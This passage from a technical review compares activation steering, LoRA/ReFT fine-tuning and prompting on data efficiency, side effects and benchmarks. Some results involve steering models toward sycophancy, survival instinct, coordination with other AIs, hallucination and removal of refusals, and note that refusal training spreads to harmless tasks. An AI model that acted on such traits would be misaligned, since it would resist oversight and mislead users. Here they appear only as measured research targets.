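Hsu and colleagues tested four open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion weights. In most of their eleven tasks, the model has to do something it wasn't asked to do, or was even told not to do. For example, it has to reason step by step when told to give a math answer without any explanation, and use rare, technical words when asked for childlike vocabulary. Other target behaviors are translating a quote into both Chinese and French when the prompt names no language, programming in C++, turning a negative film review into a positive one, and refusing toxic requests. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response that shows the target behavior. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the responses for five tasks, and the rest came from existing datasets.

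CLAS steers after every layer. Each layer's steering direction comes from tagged prompts and stays fixed. Training on completions adjusts only the list $c$, which turns an activation into a steering strength. The list starts at zero, so the model begins unsteered. Its last entry sets a base strength, and the others raise or lower it depending on the activation. If the others stayed at zero, CLAS would be ordinary steering with one strength per layer.

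Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA and ReFT, both at rank 1, on the same completions with the same objective. For a baseline with one fixed strength, they kept the directions from CLAS, generated responses at 20 strengths, and chose the strength whose responses got the best grades. They ran this baseline only with 10 prompts, since generating responses takes more compute as the number of prompts grows. The table shows average scores over the eleven tasks, in percent.

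| Model | Completions | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 51.3 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | – | 68.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 450 | – | 69.6 | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 65.1 | 86.5 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | – | 88.6 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 450 | – | 89.5 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
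| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | – | 82.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 450 | – | 86.4 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 | 74.4 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | – | 90.8 | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 450 | – | 90.1 | 87.4 | 85.9 |

With 10 completions, the fixed vector already trails LoRA on three of the four models. CLAS leads on three models and ties with ReFT on the smallest. On the two smaller Llama models, LoRA overtakes CLAS somewhere between 10 and 100 completions. At 100, it leads CLAS by 4.5 and 7.0 points on those models, and ReFT does about as well as LoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, CLAS is still about a point ahead of LoRA with 100 completions.

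A one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better, because with 50 test prompts per task, an eleven-task average near 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two averages is about 2.4 points, or somewhat less because all methods answered the same prompts. LoRA's leads on the smaller Llama models are probably real. Hsu and colleagues repeated the 10-completion runs with four random seeds, and the averages varied by less than 2 points. In those runs, the three trained methods averaged within half a point of one another on Llama-3.2-1B.

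One of the eleven tasks, removing a model's refusals, distorts the averages. With 10 completions, steering succeeded on this task while LoRA and ReFT scored almost zero, and a single task can shift an eleven-task average by up to 9 points. Hsu and colleagues therefore also report averages over the other ten tasks, but only for 10 completions.

| Model, 10 completions | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
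|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

On these ten tasks, LoRA beats the fixed vector for every model. CLAS matches LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B but trails ReFT by almost 7 points on Llama-3.2-1B. For small models, the crossover may therefore come at or before 10 completions.

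The omitted task can't account for all of LoRA's improvement at 100 completions. Even if LoRA scored a perfect 100 on that task, its average on the other ten must have risen from 83 to at least 86 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62 to at least 73 on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Why LoRA got worse at 450 completions

Between 100 and 450 completions, LoRA's average fell by 1 to 7 points on each of the four models. The drops on the two smaller Llama models, 5.1 and 6.8 points, are hard to attribute to chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS was ahead of LoRA again, so the two curves crossed twice. Two curves that follow the $b + a/n$ error law can cross only once, so something besides the number of examples must have changed.

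The training recipe is the most likely cause. Hsu and colleagues describe using the same learning rate, batches of 10 examples and up to 8 passes through the data at every dataset size. That allows at most 8 updates to the trained parameters with 10 completions, 80 with 100, and 360 with 450. A recipe that suits 80 updates may be too aggressive for 360. To guard against overtraining, they kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation completions. But this loss measures how well a model predicts one particular response, and many other responses would also succeed. When they used it to choose a single fixed steering strength, the average score was 16 to 27 points lower than when they chose the strength by grading the outputs.

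The training recipe may also have favored CLAS at the smallest data size. AdamW, the optimizer Hsu and colleagues used, changes a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each update. The learning rate for the base strength in CLAS was 0.1 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen, compared with 0.003 for everything else. In eight updates, the base strength can therefore move by about 0.8 for Llama and 4 for Qwen, close to the largest fixed strengths they tried for those models, 1 and 4. LoRA had no comparable adjustment, so its weak results with 10 completions may partly reflect too few updates rather than too few examples.

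With rank 4 and a lower learning rate, LoRA's ten-task average at 10 completions rose by 4 to 6 points on three models and fell by 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These changes are as large as most of the gaps between methods. A LoRA tuned separately for each training-set size might have overtaken CLAS earlier and kept its lead at 450 completions.

### What the tagged prompts contribute

Besides the completions, CLAS had its tagged prompts, up to 200 per task for finding the directions and up to 100 more for choosing the classifier's settings. Hsu and colleagues reused the same directions at 100 and 450 completions. In addition, each trained method used as many validation completions as training completions. The full label budget per task at the smallest size was therefore:

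| Method | Tagged prompts | Completions | Graded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | up to 300 | 0 | at least 200 |
| CLAS | up to 300 | 20 | 0 |
| LoRA or ReFT | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Hsu and colleagues trained the strengths of CLAS along two kinds of random direction, which require no tags, using the same 10 completions. Across the eleven tasks, CLAS then averaged 71 to 72 on Qwen2.5-7B (LoRA averaged 72), 66 to 71 on Llama-3.1-70B (LoRA 71), 61 to 63 on Llama-3.1-8B (LoRA 76) and 47 to 49 on Llama-3.2-1B (LoRA 57). Without the tags, CLAS at best matches LoRA, so its lead at 10 completions depends on them.

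The labels matter only for some tasks. On math, C++, translation and three other tasks, a random direction worked about as well as one from a classifier. On vocabulary, the random direction improved the score by only 7 points, compared with 70 for the classifier's direction. A random direction with a fixed strength achieved little on nearly every task. So for math, CLAS must mostly learn how to vary the strength between tokens and layers, and the later layers presumably turn that variation into a change of behavior.

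In nine of the eleven tasks, tagging the examples took almost no effort. Hsu and colleagues inserted each text into two templates, one that asked for the target behavior and one that didn't, and tagged each example by its template. But anyone who can write such a template can also use it as a prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting this way averaged 86.8 over the ten tasks, against 86.3 for CLAS. On Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 55.9, against 58.3 for CLAS and 65.1 for ReFT. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because the steered models often had to overcome an instruction to do the opposite.

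No template can turn a harmless message into a real toxic one. The directions for the toxicity task came from 180 labeled messages, 90 of them toxic. The company with ten real cases of misuse would have one ninth as many positive examples, and these experiments don't show how CLAS would perform with a direction built from so few.

### Where a varying strength helps

The methods can differ much more on individual tasks than in their average scores. With 10 completions, a fixed vector scored between 69 and 93 on technical vocabulary, depending on the model, while LoRA scored between 20 and 67. On translation into two languages, LoRA scored 97 or 98 on the three larger models, and the fixed vector scored about 50. LoRA had therefore overtaken the fixed vector on translation well before 10 completions, but had not yet done so on vocabulary.

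The benefit of varying the steering strength also depends on the task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS scored 34 points higher than the fixed vector on math and 22 points higher on translation, but only 1.5 points higher on film reviews and 5 points lower on vocabulary. Making the tone more positive or more technical requires much the same steering throughout a response, while translating into Chinese and then French requires different steering at different points, which a fixed vector can't provide.

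Hsu and colleagues tested this limitation by asking models for a structured output with three fields: two edited versions of a document and one exact copy. They tried to steer the two edited versions in opposite directions, for example toward negative and positive sentiment. Reversing the sign of the steering strength reverses the sentiment. None of the 40 fixed strengths they tried, positive and negative, did well on both edited fields, and large strengths also broke the output format. CLAS, trained on 10 examples with 10 more for validation, steered both fields correctly and left the copy nearly perfect. The failure of every fixed strength fits the theory's explanation of the error floor for fixed vectors.

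### Learned directions as detectors

Rank-1 LoRA and ReFT also learn one direction per layer, so fine-tuning for control might also produce a detector. To test this, Hsu and colleagues measured how far the last token's activation for each prompt extended along a method's direction. They then fit a yes-or-no classifier to this number using up to 100 labeled prompts, and tested it on up to 100 others.

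On Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from CLAS classified 95 percent of prompts correctly, averaged over layers and tasks. LoRA's directions reached 72 percent, ReFT's 69 and random directions 67, where guessing would give 50. At the best layer for each task, the figures were 99, 93, 93 and 90 percent, in the same order. The high score for random directions suggests that the test is easy. In most tasks, the two classes differ by the fixed wording of a template, and with 32 layers to choose from, a random direction will often separate the classes at one of them by chance.

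Toxic messages are a better test, because the two classes contain different real messages. In the same model, the CLAS directions averaged 82 percent across layers, compared with 56 percent for LoRA and 54 percent for ReFT. At the best layer, the figures were 90, 69 and 68 percent. However, the training was very unequal, because the CLAS directions came from tags for exactly this distinction, while the LoRA and ReFT directions came from 10 completions that taught the model how to respond.

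The learned directions also had little in common with the classifier's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute cosine between the CLAS and LoRA directions was between 0.01 and 0.05 depending on the task, close to the 0.01 expected of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Yet both methods produced the target behavior on most tasks. A direction can change a behavior without being one along which the model represents it, so tags are more useful than completions to someone who needs both control and detection.

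### Effects on other tasks

A model that learns to reason step by step may also get worse at translation. Hsu and colleagues steered each model toward one task with 10 completions and then tested it on all eleven, this time with prompts that asked for each task normally. The table shows the change in the eleven-task average, in points, relative to the original model.

| Target | Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
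|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math reasoning | Llama-3.2-1B | −2.7 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Math reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.6 | +1.3 | −4.7 | −8.9 |
| Math reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | −13.5 | −6.5 | −2.7 | −7.0 |
| Math reasoning | Llama-3.1-70B | −14.3 | −5.5 | −5.1 | −10.8 |
| Refusing toxic requests | Llama-3.2-1B | +0.1 | −3.5 | −7.5 | −17.6 |
| Refusing toxic requests | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.5 | −11.8 | −15.4 | −14.5 |
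| Refusing toxic requests | Llama-3.1-8B | −12.2 | −7.8 | −21.7 | −22.2 |
| Refusing toxic requests | Llama-3.1-70B | −8.0 | −30.5 | −34.0 | −55.1 |

The fixed vector did the most damage on average when the target was math and the least when the target was refusal. The pattern for LoRA was nearly the reverse. When refusal was the target, the trained methods probably taught the models to refuse harmless requests too. On Llama-3.1-70B, CLAS lost 88 points on multiple-choice questions and 85 on translation, and ReFT lost 94 on general instructions. The averages understate these losses because they include the improvement on the target task.

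No method is reliably the safest with so few examples. Broad tests can also miss the damage. For example, steering toward math barely changed performance on general instructions but reduced it much more on narrower tasks.

### LoRA and query steering on truthful answers

Luo and colleagues measured how such damage changes as the training set grows. They steer inside the attention step, where each layer has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query and a key for every token. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much information the head takes from each earlier token. Query steering adds a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ to every query. They calculate $r$ as a difference of means, using the queries instead of whole activations. Their own method, SKOP, then removes part of this vector to protect the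 model's other abilities.

They compared both forms of steering with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same number of examples $N$ to construct the vectors or to train LoRA. The target was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model graded whether the answers were truthful and informative. They measured general ability by averaging scores on four benchmarks, which tested following precise instructions, science, everyday reasoning and grade-school math.

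SKOP matched ordinary query steering on TruthfulQA at every $N$, and both scored well above LoRA. General ability fell steadily with LoRA as $N$ grew, but with SKOP it stayed stable and close to the unsteered model's. The general ability scores are averages over TruthfulQA and three other steering targets.

| Method | TruthfulQA | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
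| Query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |

Ordinary query steering damaged general ability even more than LoRA did, so only SKOP, the corrected version, is clearly better than LoRA on both truthfulness and general ability. Its lead on truthfulness doesn't depend on the judge model, since it also led on a multiple-choice version of the test. There, LoRA raised accuracy from 72.0 to 75.0 percent and SKOP raised it to 84.2. The gains were much smaller on Google's Gemma-9B-IT, where LoRA raised accuracy from 83.5 to 83.9 percent and SKOP raised it to 86.4.

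The comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Luo and colleagues used only one LoRA configuration, rank 16 on the query and key matrices. They present it as a reference point, not as a full comparison with fine-tuning. Training only these matrices changes which positions each attention head attends to, but it doesn't change the feed-forward blocks or how each head processes the information at those positions. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to the last feed-forward matrix, and on the same 8B model it gained 12 points when the number of completions rose from 10 to 100.

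LoRA's steady decline in general ability may also come from its settings. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, a larger training set means more updates and a model further from the original. Luo and colleagues don't describe retuning LoRA for each $N$. A fairer test would train LoRA to a given TruthfulQA score at each $N$ and then compare the loss of general ability. Their result does show that more data can make fine-tuning worse overall if someone uses a standard configuration without checking its side effects.

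SKOP also uses 4,000 texts that need no labels and aren't included in $N$, drawn equally from four datasets of math problems, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Processing them takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. But the math problems come from the same dataset as one of the four ability tests, which could favor SKOP. Luo and colleagues measured general ability at 26.6 with ordinary query steering, 42.7 with SKOP using only reading-comprehension texts, and 55.5 with SKOP using the full mixture. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on using texts that match the tests, but some of it does.

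SKOP also works with fewer than 4,000 texts. With 250, it already preserved far more general ability than ordinary query steering, and beyond about 1,000 the improvement was negligible. The texts add nothing to the label budget, but choosing the steering strength does, because Luo and colleagues graded outputs at a range of values to set it.

### Attention rerouting

Luo and colleagues attribute the damage from query steering to changes in where the model looks. Let $k_j$ be the key of token $j$ and $m$ the number of entries in a key. Steering adds $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}$ to the score of token $j$. A head turns scores into attention by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so an equal increase for all tokens has no effect. What matters is the change in the gap between two tokens $a$ and $b$:

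$$\Delta_{ab} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{m}}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an important token scores 3 points above an unimportant one. It then gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much attention. If steering reduces the gap to 1 point, the ratio falls to $e^1 \approx 2.7$. Because a text has many more unimportant tokens than important ones, the unimportant tokens together can then receive most of the head's attention.

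In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80 percent of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering at a strength of 4 reduced the focus tokens' share of attention by at least 10 percentage points in 31 percent of cases, where a case is one head at one generation step.

The errors fit this account. When steered toward power-seeking language, the model claimed that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, though it did. On 100 math problems, steering lowered accuracy from 75 to 53 percent, and the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 percent of its answers. With SKOP, accuracy was 70 percent and the model made that claim in only 1 percent of its answers, though it expressed almost as much interest in power.

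Preventing all changes in attention would be no solution, because query steering works only by changing attention. SKOP blocks only shifts between focus and tail tokens. It collects the differences $k_a - k_b$ between focus and tail keys from the 4,000 texts, finds the few directions $U$ that account for 90 percent of their total squared length, and removes those directions from the steering vector:

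$$\tilde r = r - UU^{\top} r$$

It does this only in the 20 percent of heads where steering would disturb the gaps most. The other heads keep the original vector.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether the part of the vector that SKOP removes causes the damage. They steered only the 20 percent of heads most at risk, using the full vector, the part SKOP keeps, or the part it removes. General ability is the average score on two benchmarks, one for everyday reasoning and one for math. The last column shows how often the focus tokens lost at least 10 points of attention.

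| Vector used | TruthfulQA | General ability | Large loss of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 12% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33% |
| Removed part, rescaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 57% |

The part of the steering vector that SKOP keeps produced 88 percent of the improvement in truthfulness and 21 percent of the damage. The removed part did more harm than the kept part at equal length, so SKOP doesn't succeed merely by weakening the steering. A second control, with all heads steered, also supports this conclusion. Shrinking the vectors in the risky heads to their length under SKOP gave a general ability score of 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP, with almost equal truthfulness.

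This is good evidence that rerouted attention causes much of the damage from query steering. It doesn't explain LoRA's decline, because Luo and colleagues report no attention measurements for the LoRA models. LoRA on query and key matrices could reroute attention in the same way, and more training might increase the effect, but this is a guess. Luo and colleagues also limit their explanation to query steering. A vector added to the whole activation changes queries, keys and the feed-forward blocks at once.

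### How much data a steering vector can use

Steering improves with more data up to a point. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of contrastive pairs used by AUSteer, a method that changes at most 100 individual entries of the activations. For each entry, AUSteer calculates the share of pairs in which the entry is higher for the positive text and the share in which it is lower. It then scales the entries with the most consistent differences up or down. On Gemma2-9B-it, accuracy rose with the number of pairs, but 300 to 500 pairs did about as well as 1,000.

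Methods like AUSteer need more than a handful of pairs, probably because unrelated entries can look consistent by chance when there are few. With 10 independent pairs, an entry unrelated to the property has a 1 in 512 chance of differing in the same direction in all of them. Among 100,000 such entries, about 195 would do so, which is more than AUSteer selects in total. With 300 pairs, the most consistent unrelated entry would differ in the same direction in only about 63 percent of them, so the useful entries are much easier to identify.

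Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right entries. On Gemma2-9B-it, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five reasoning and math tasks from 78.2 to 84.0 percent, but only to 79.1 percent with randomly chosen entries. Besides the pairs, the method needs further labeled examples to tune the number of entries and the strength for each task. Feng and colleagues found that 100 were enough on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where average accuracy was 61.0 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for a full search.

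More data may also allow stronger steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with differences of means at one layer and had GPT-4.1 grade how strongly the responses expressed a trait. With few examples, the grade peaked at a low steering strength. With more examples, it kept rising at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Bas and Novak conclude that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce its noise. They plot this result for only one behavior, a vegan persona, so it is unclear whether it holds for others.

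The estimation model from the theory section predicts the same pattern. With $n$ examples, each unit of strength pushes an activation by 10 in the right direction and by $\sqrt{8{,}192/n}$ in unrelated directions, which is 29 for $n = 10$ and 9 for $n = 100$. If the text breaks down once the unrelated push reaches 60, a limit made up for illustration, the strength can go up to about 2 with 10 examples and 6.6 with 100. The usable strength grows with $\sqrt{n}$ until the push in the right direction itself becomes harmful.

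The estimation model also explains why steering improved as the data grew even though the vectors got shorter, which Bas and Novak found counterintuitive. In the model, the vector's length falls from about 30 at $n = 10$ to 13 at $n = 100$ because the noise in it shrinks.

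## Benchmarks that compare the methods at one fixed budget

Tests at a single budget can't show how much data one method needs to overtake another, but they take little work to run, so they cover more behaviors than the experiments above. Most use between 72 and 1,000 examples per behavior, a range in which those experiments gave conflicting results on whether LoRA had already overtaken steering.

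### The 2023 dispute over sycophancy

In 2023, the developers of contrastive activation addition argued with critics over whether steering could do anything that fine-tuning on the same data could not. The developers predicted that steering would add to the effect of fine-tuning. The critics expected ordinary training to leave no blatant sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts are) for steering to remove.

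The developers tested a Llama 2 chat model on multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer. They used these questions to compute a steering vector for one layer. They also fine-tuned that layer on the same questions, with the rest of the model frozen, training one version to choose the letter of the sycophantic answer and another to avoid it. The fine-tuned models gave the trained answer on more than 95 percent of held-out questions. The developers then asked open-ended questions and had Anthropic's Claude 2 judge the answers. Steering increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did. Both methods reduced it to about zero, but the original model was sycophantic in only about 8 percent of its answers, which left almost no room for the reductions to differ.

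Fine-tuning could in principle have found the same steering vector by changing one bias term in that layer. The developers argued that it didn't because the training gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the desired letter. If $p$ is the probability of that letter, the gradient of the training objective with respect to its score is $1-p$, so an example with $p = 0.99$ has little further effect on training. The activations at the two letters still differ, however, and the difference may include things that choosing a letter doesn't require, such as an inclination to please the user. A critic replied that fine-tuning might gain some of the same benefit if the training examples were reweighted to count equally, as they do in a difference of means.

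The more serious objection was that anyone who wants a model to write differently would train it on written answers or preference pairs, not only on picking letters. A written answer carries far more information than a letter. The experiment is therefore good evidence for someone who has only multiple-choice labels, but weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

### The same comparison on seven behaviors

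Panickssery and colleagues extended the comparison to seven behaviors, with 290 to 1,000 contrastive pairs for each. This time they fine-tuned all of Llama 2 7B Chat's weights in one pass over the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 graded free-text answers to 50 test prompts on a scale up to 10. The table shows the scores for attempts to increase each behavior, with a steering strength of 1.

| Behavior | Original model | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
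|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Accepting correction | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning had the larger effect on five of the seven behaviors, even though it was trained on answer letters and tested on free text. Steering did better only on immediate rewards and sycophancy. When the aim was to reduce the behaviors, fine-tuning did better on four and steering on three. Fine-tuning against hallucination made it slightly more common in free text.

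The fine-tuned model's free-text sycophancy score can't show how well the training would have generalized, because the model had not learned the task it was trained on. It chose the sycophantic letter on only 44 percent of held-out multiple-choice questions, and the average probability it gave that letter fell from 0.69 before training to 0.48 after. Panickssery and colleagues describe the result as a spectacular failure to generalize, but the earlier experiment, with more than 95 percent accuracy on held-out questions, is better evidence of how well fine-tuning generalizes.

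Neither method was at its best in this comparison. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or the number of training passes for fine-tuning, and the table shows steering at only one strength, though they found that much higher strengths made the text worse. The developers' prediction that the two methods would stack held for accepting correction, hallucination and immediate rewards, where adding the steering vector to the fine-tuned model increased the score further. For refusal, adding the vector canceled the effect of fine-tuning.

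### AxBench

Seven behaviors are too few for a general ranking. AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, tests hundreds of concepts and includes prompting, steering and several kinds of fine-tuning. Its concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from unlabeled text, and a language model then writes a short description of each direction, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each of the four main datasets contains 500 concepts from a single layer, and the four layers are two from Google's Gemma-2-2B and two from Gemma-2-9B.

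Each method uses 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. A judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table shows average scores for concepts from layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
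| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. The share of answers with no rating of 0 is therefore at least half the average score and at most the average score itself. On the 2B model, that share is between 9 and 18 percent for the difference of means and between 36 and 71 percent for full fine-tuning.

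Prompting scored highest on both models, by a narrow margin on the smaller one and a wide margin on the larger. Since the average score for a concept is between 0 and 2, its standard deviation across concepts can't exceed 1. The standard error over 500 concepts is therefore at most 0.045, so the large gaps are too big to be sampling noise. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain, because Wu and colleagues ran it only on the 2B model and on 20 concepts, where the standard error could be as high as 0.22. Its apparent lead over LoRA is much smaller than that.

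The difference of means and ReFT-r1 both steer with a fixed vector at one layer, but ReFT-r1 scored two to three times as high, so a fixed vector can steer much better than the difference of means does. Noise explains some of the gap. In the theory section's estimation example, the direction estimated from 72 examples per class has a cosine of 0.68 with the true direction. But ReFT-r1 had the same 72 positive examples, and it was trained on every token in them to find a direction that makes such responses more probable. The difference of means only captures how texts with the concept differ from texts without it, including differences that don't affect what the model writes.

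The methods ranked very differently at detecting concepts. Difference of means was among the best detectors, while sparse autoencoders again did poorly. This matches the theory section's prediction that noise in a vector harms detection far less than it harms steering. AxBench's detection test didn't include a fine-tuned classifier, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

The steering test suits prompting unusually well. Every target has a short description in words, and chat models learn to do things like mention a topic on request during their original training. The test would be harder for prompting if the behavior were hard to describe or the model tended to resist it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar point about fairness, though they accept that prompting's advantage matters in practice.

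### Training steering vectors on preferences

Much of the gap between steering vectors and prompting came from how researchers trained the vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, replaced imitation of written responses with a preference objective called RePS. They used the 72 AxBench responses that contain the concept, and generated an ordinary response to each of the same instructions. Let $y^{+}$ be the response with the concept, $y^{-}$ the ordinary one, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. With the steering vector active, training increases

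$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log p(y^{+}\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log p(y^{-}\mid x)$$

Dividing by length keeps the objective from favoring a response just because it is short. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns $y^{+}$ a much lower probability than $y^{-}$. Training also runs the model with the vector's direction removed from the activations and rewards the opposite preference, so the same vector is trained both to produce the concept and to suppress it.

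Training in BiPO, an earlier preference method, measures progress relative to the original model, which discourages large departures from that model's behavior. This is a problem when the target behavior is one the original model would almost never show, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. On the four Gemma-2 datasets, BiPO vectors scored about 0.2, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for RePS.

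The next table shows the results for models of up to 27 billion parameters. The scores for Gemma-3 are not comparable with those for Gemma-2, because Gemma-3 could give answers up to six times as long and was tested on a different set of 100 concepts.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector trained on responses | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
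| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

On the 2B model, all three kinds of intervention can beat prompting, and LoRA beats the steering vector at both layers. On the two largest models, the vector scores almost 0.3 higher than LoRA. A greater need for data would not easily explain LoRA's lower scores there, because LoRA wins on the smallest model with the same 72 pairs. The training settings may be the cause. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 168 combinations for each method on the Gemma-3 models, but they suspect that a wider search would improve LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT's score of 0.436 on the 27B model looks more like the result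 of failed training than of too few examples.

The preference objective, RePS, accounts for only part of the improvement in the vectors. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a vector trained on plain responses scored 0.788, while the original AxBench vector scored 0.630. For the newer vector, Wu, Yu and colleagues used different training settings and randomly varied the steering strength during training. These changes closed about 35 percent of the gap to prompting, and RePS closed another 23 percent. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS added almost nothing.

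### Steering that imitates a prompt

Since prompting works so well, researchers can also train a steering method to reproduce its effect inside the model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a model twice on the same response, once with an instruction to show some behavior and once without it. The difference between the two activations at a token is what the instruction contributes there. This difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, unlike adding the same vector at every token.

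They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,d$$

This is close to the formula for CLAS, but here the strength can't become negative, and training adjusts the direction $d$ as well as $w$ and $b$. Heyman and Vandeputte trained it in two ways. One maximizes the probability of the response text, as fine-tuning does. The other minimizes the squared distance between the steered activations and those of the prompted model. They also trained fixed vectors in both ways, and steered either one layer or all layers. The table shows the scores on AxBench, with 72 training examples per concept.

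| Layers | Strength | Training target | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | Response text | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One | Fixed | Prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One | Varying | Response text | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One | Varying | Prompted activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All | Fixed | Response text | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| All | Fixed | Prompted activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
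| All | Varying | Response text | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| All | Varying | Prompted activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last version beat prompting on both models, by 0.14 and 0.045, and it beat every fine-tuned model in the AxBench results by wider margins. On the 2B model, its advantage over prompting came from including the concept more reliably, although its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

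On the 9B model, imitating the prompted activations helped most. It added 0.23 to 0.30 in each of the four comparisons, while steering all layers added 0.12 to 0.22 and varying the strength added at most 0.07. A fixed vector at every layer came within 0.022 of prompting. On the 2B model, the number of layers steered mattered most, and imitation hurt when only one layer was steered.

Imitation probably needs few examples because the prompted activations give the model thousands of target numbers at each position and layer, whereas response text gives it only one correct token at each position. But these targets come from a prompt that already works, so the method can't teach a behavior that no prompt produces. The comparison with LoRA is also incomplete, because the LoRA models learned only from text. LoRA might improve as much if it were trained on the same activations.

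### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

Sparse autoencoders may have done poorly in AxBench more because of their labels than because of their directions. The benchmark relied on automatic descriptions, which can be wrong about how a direction affects the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched directions to concepts using the tags that users put on their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums.

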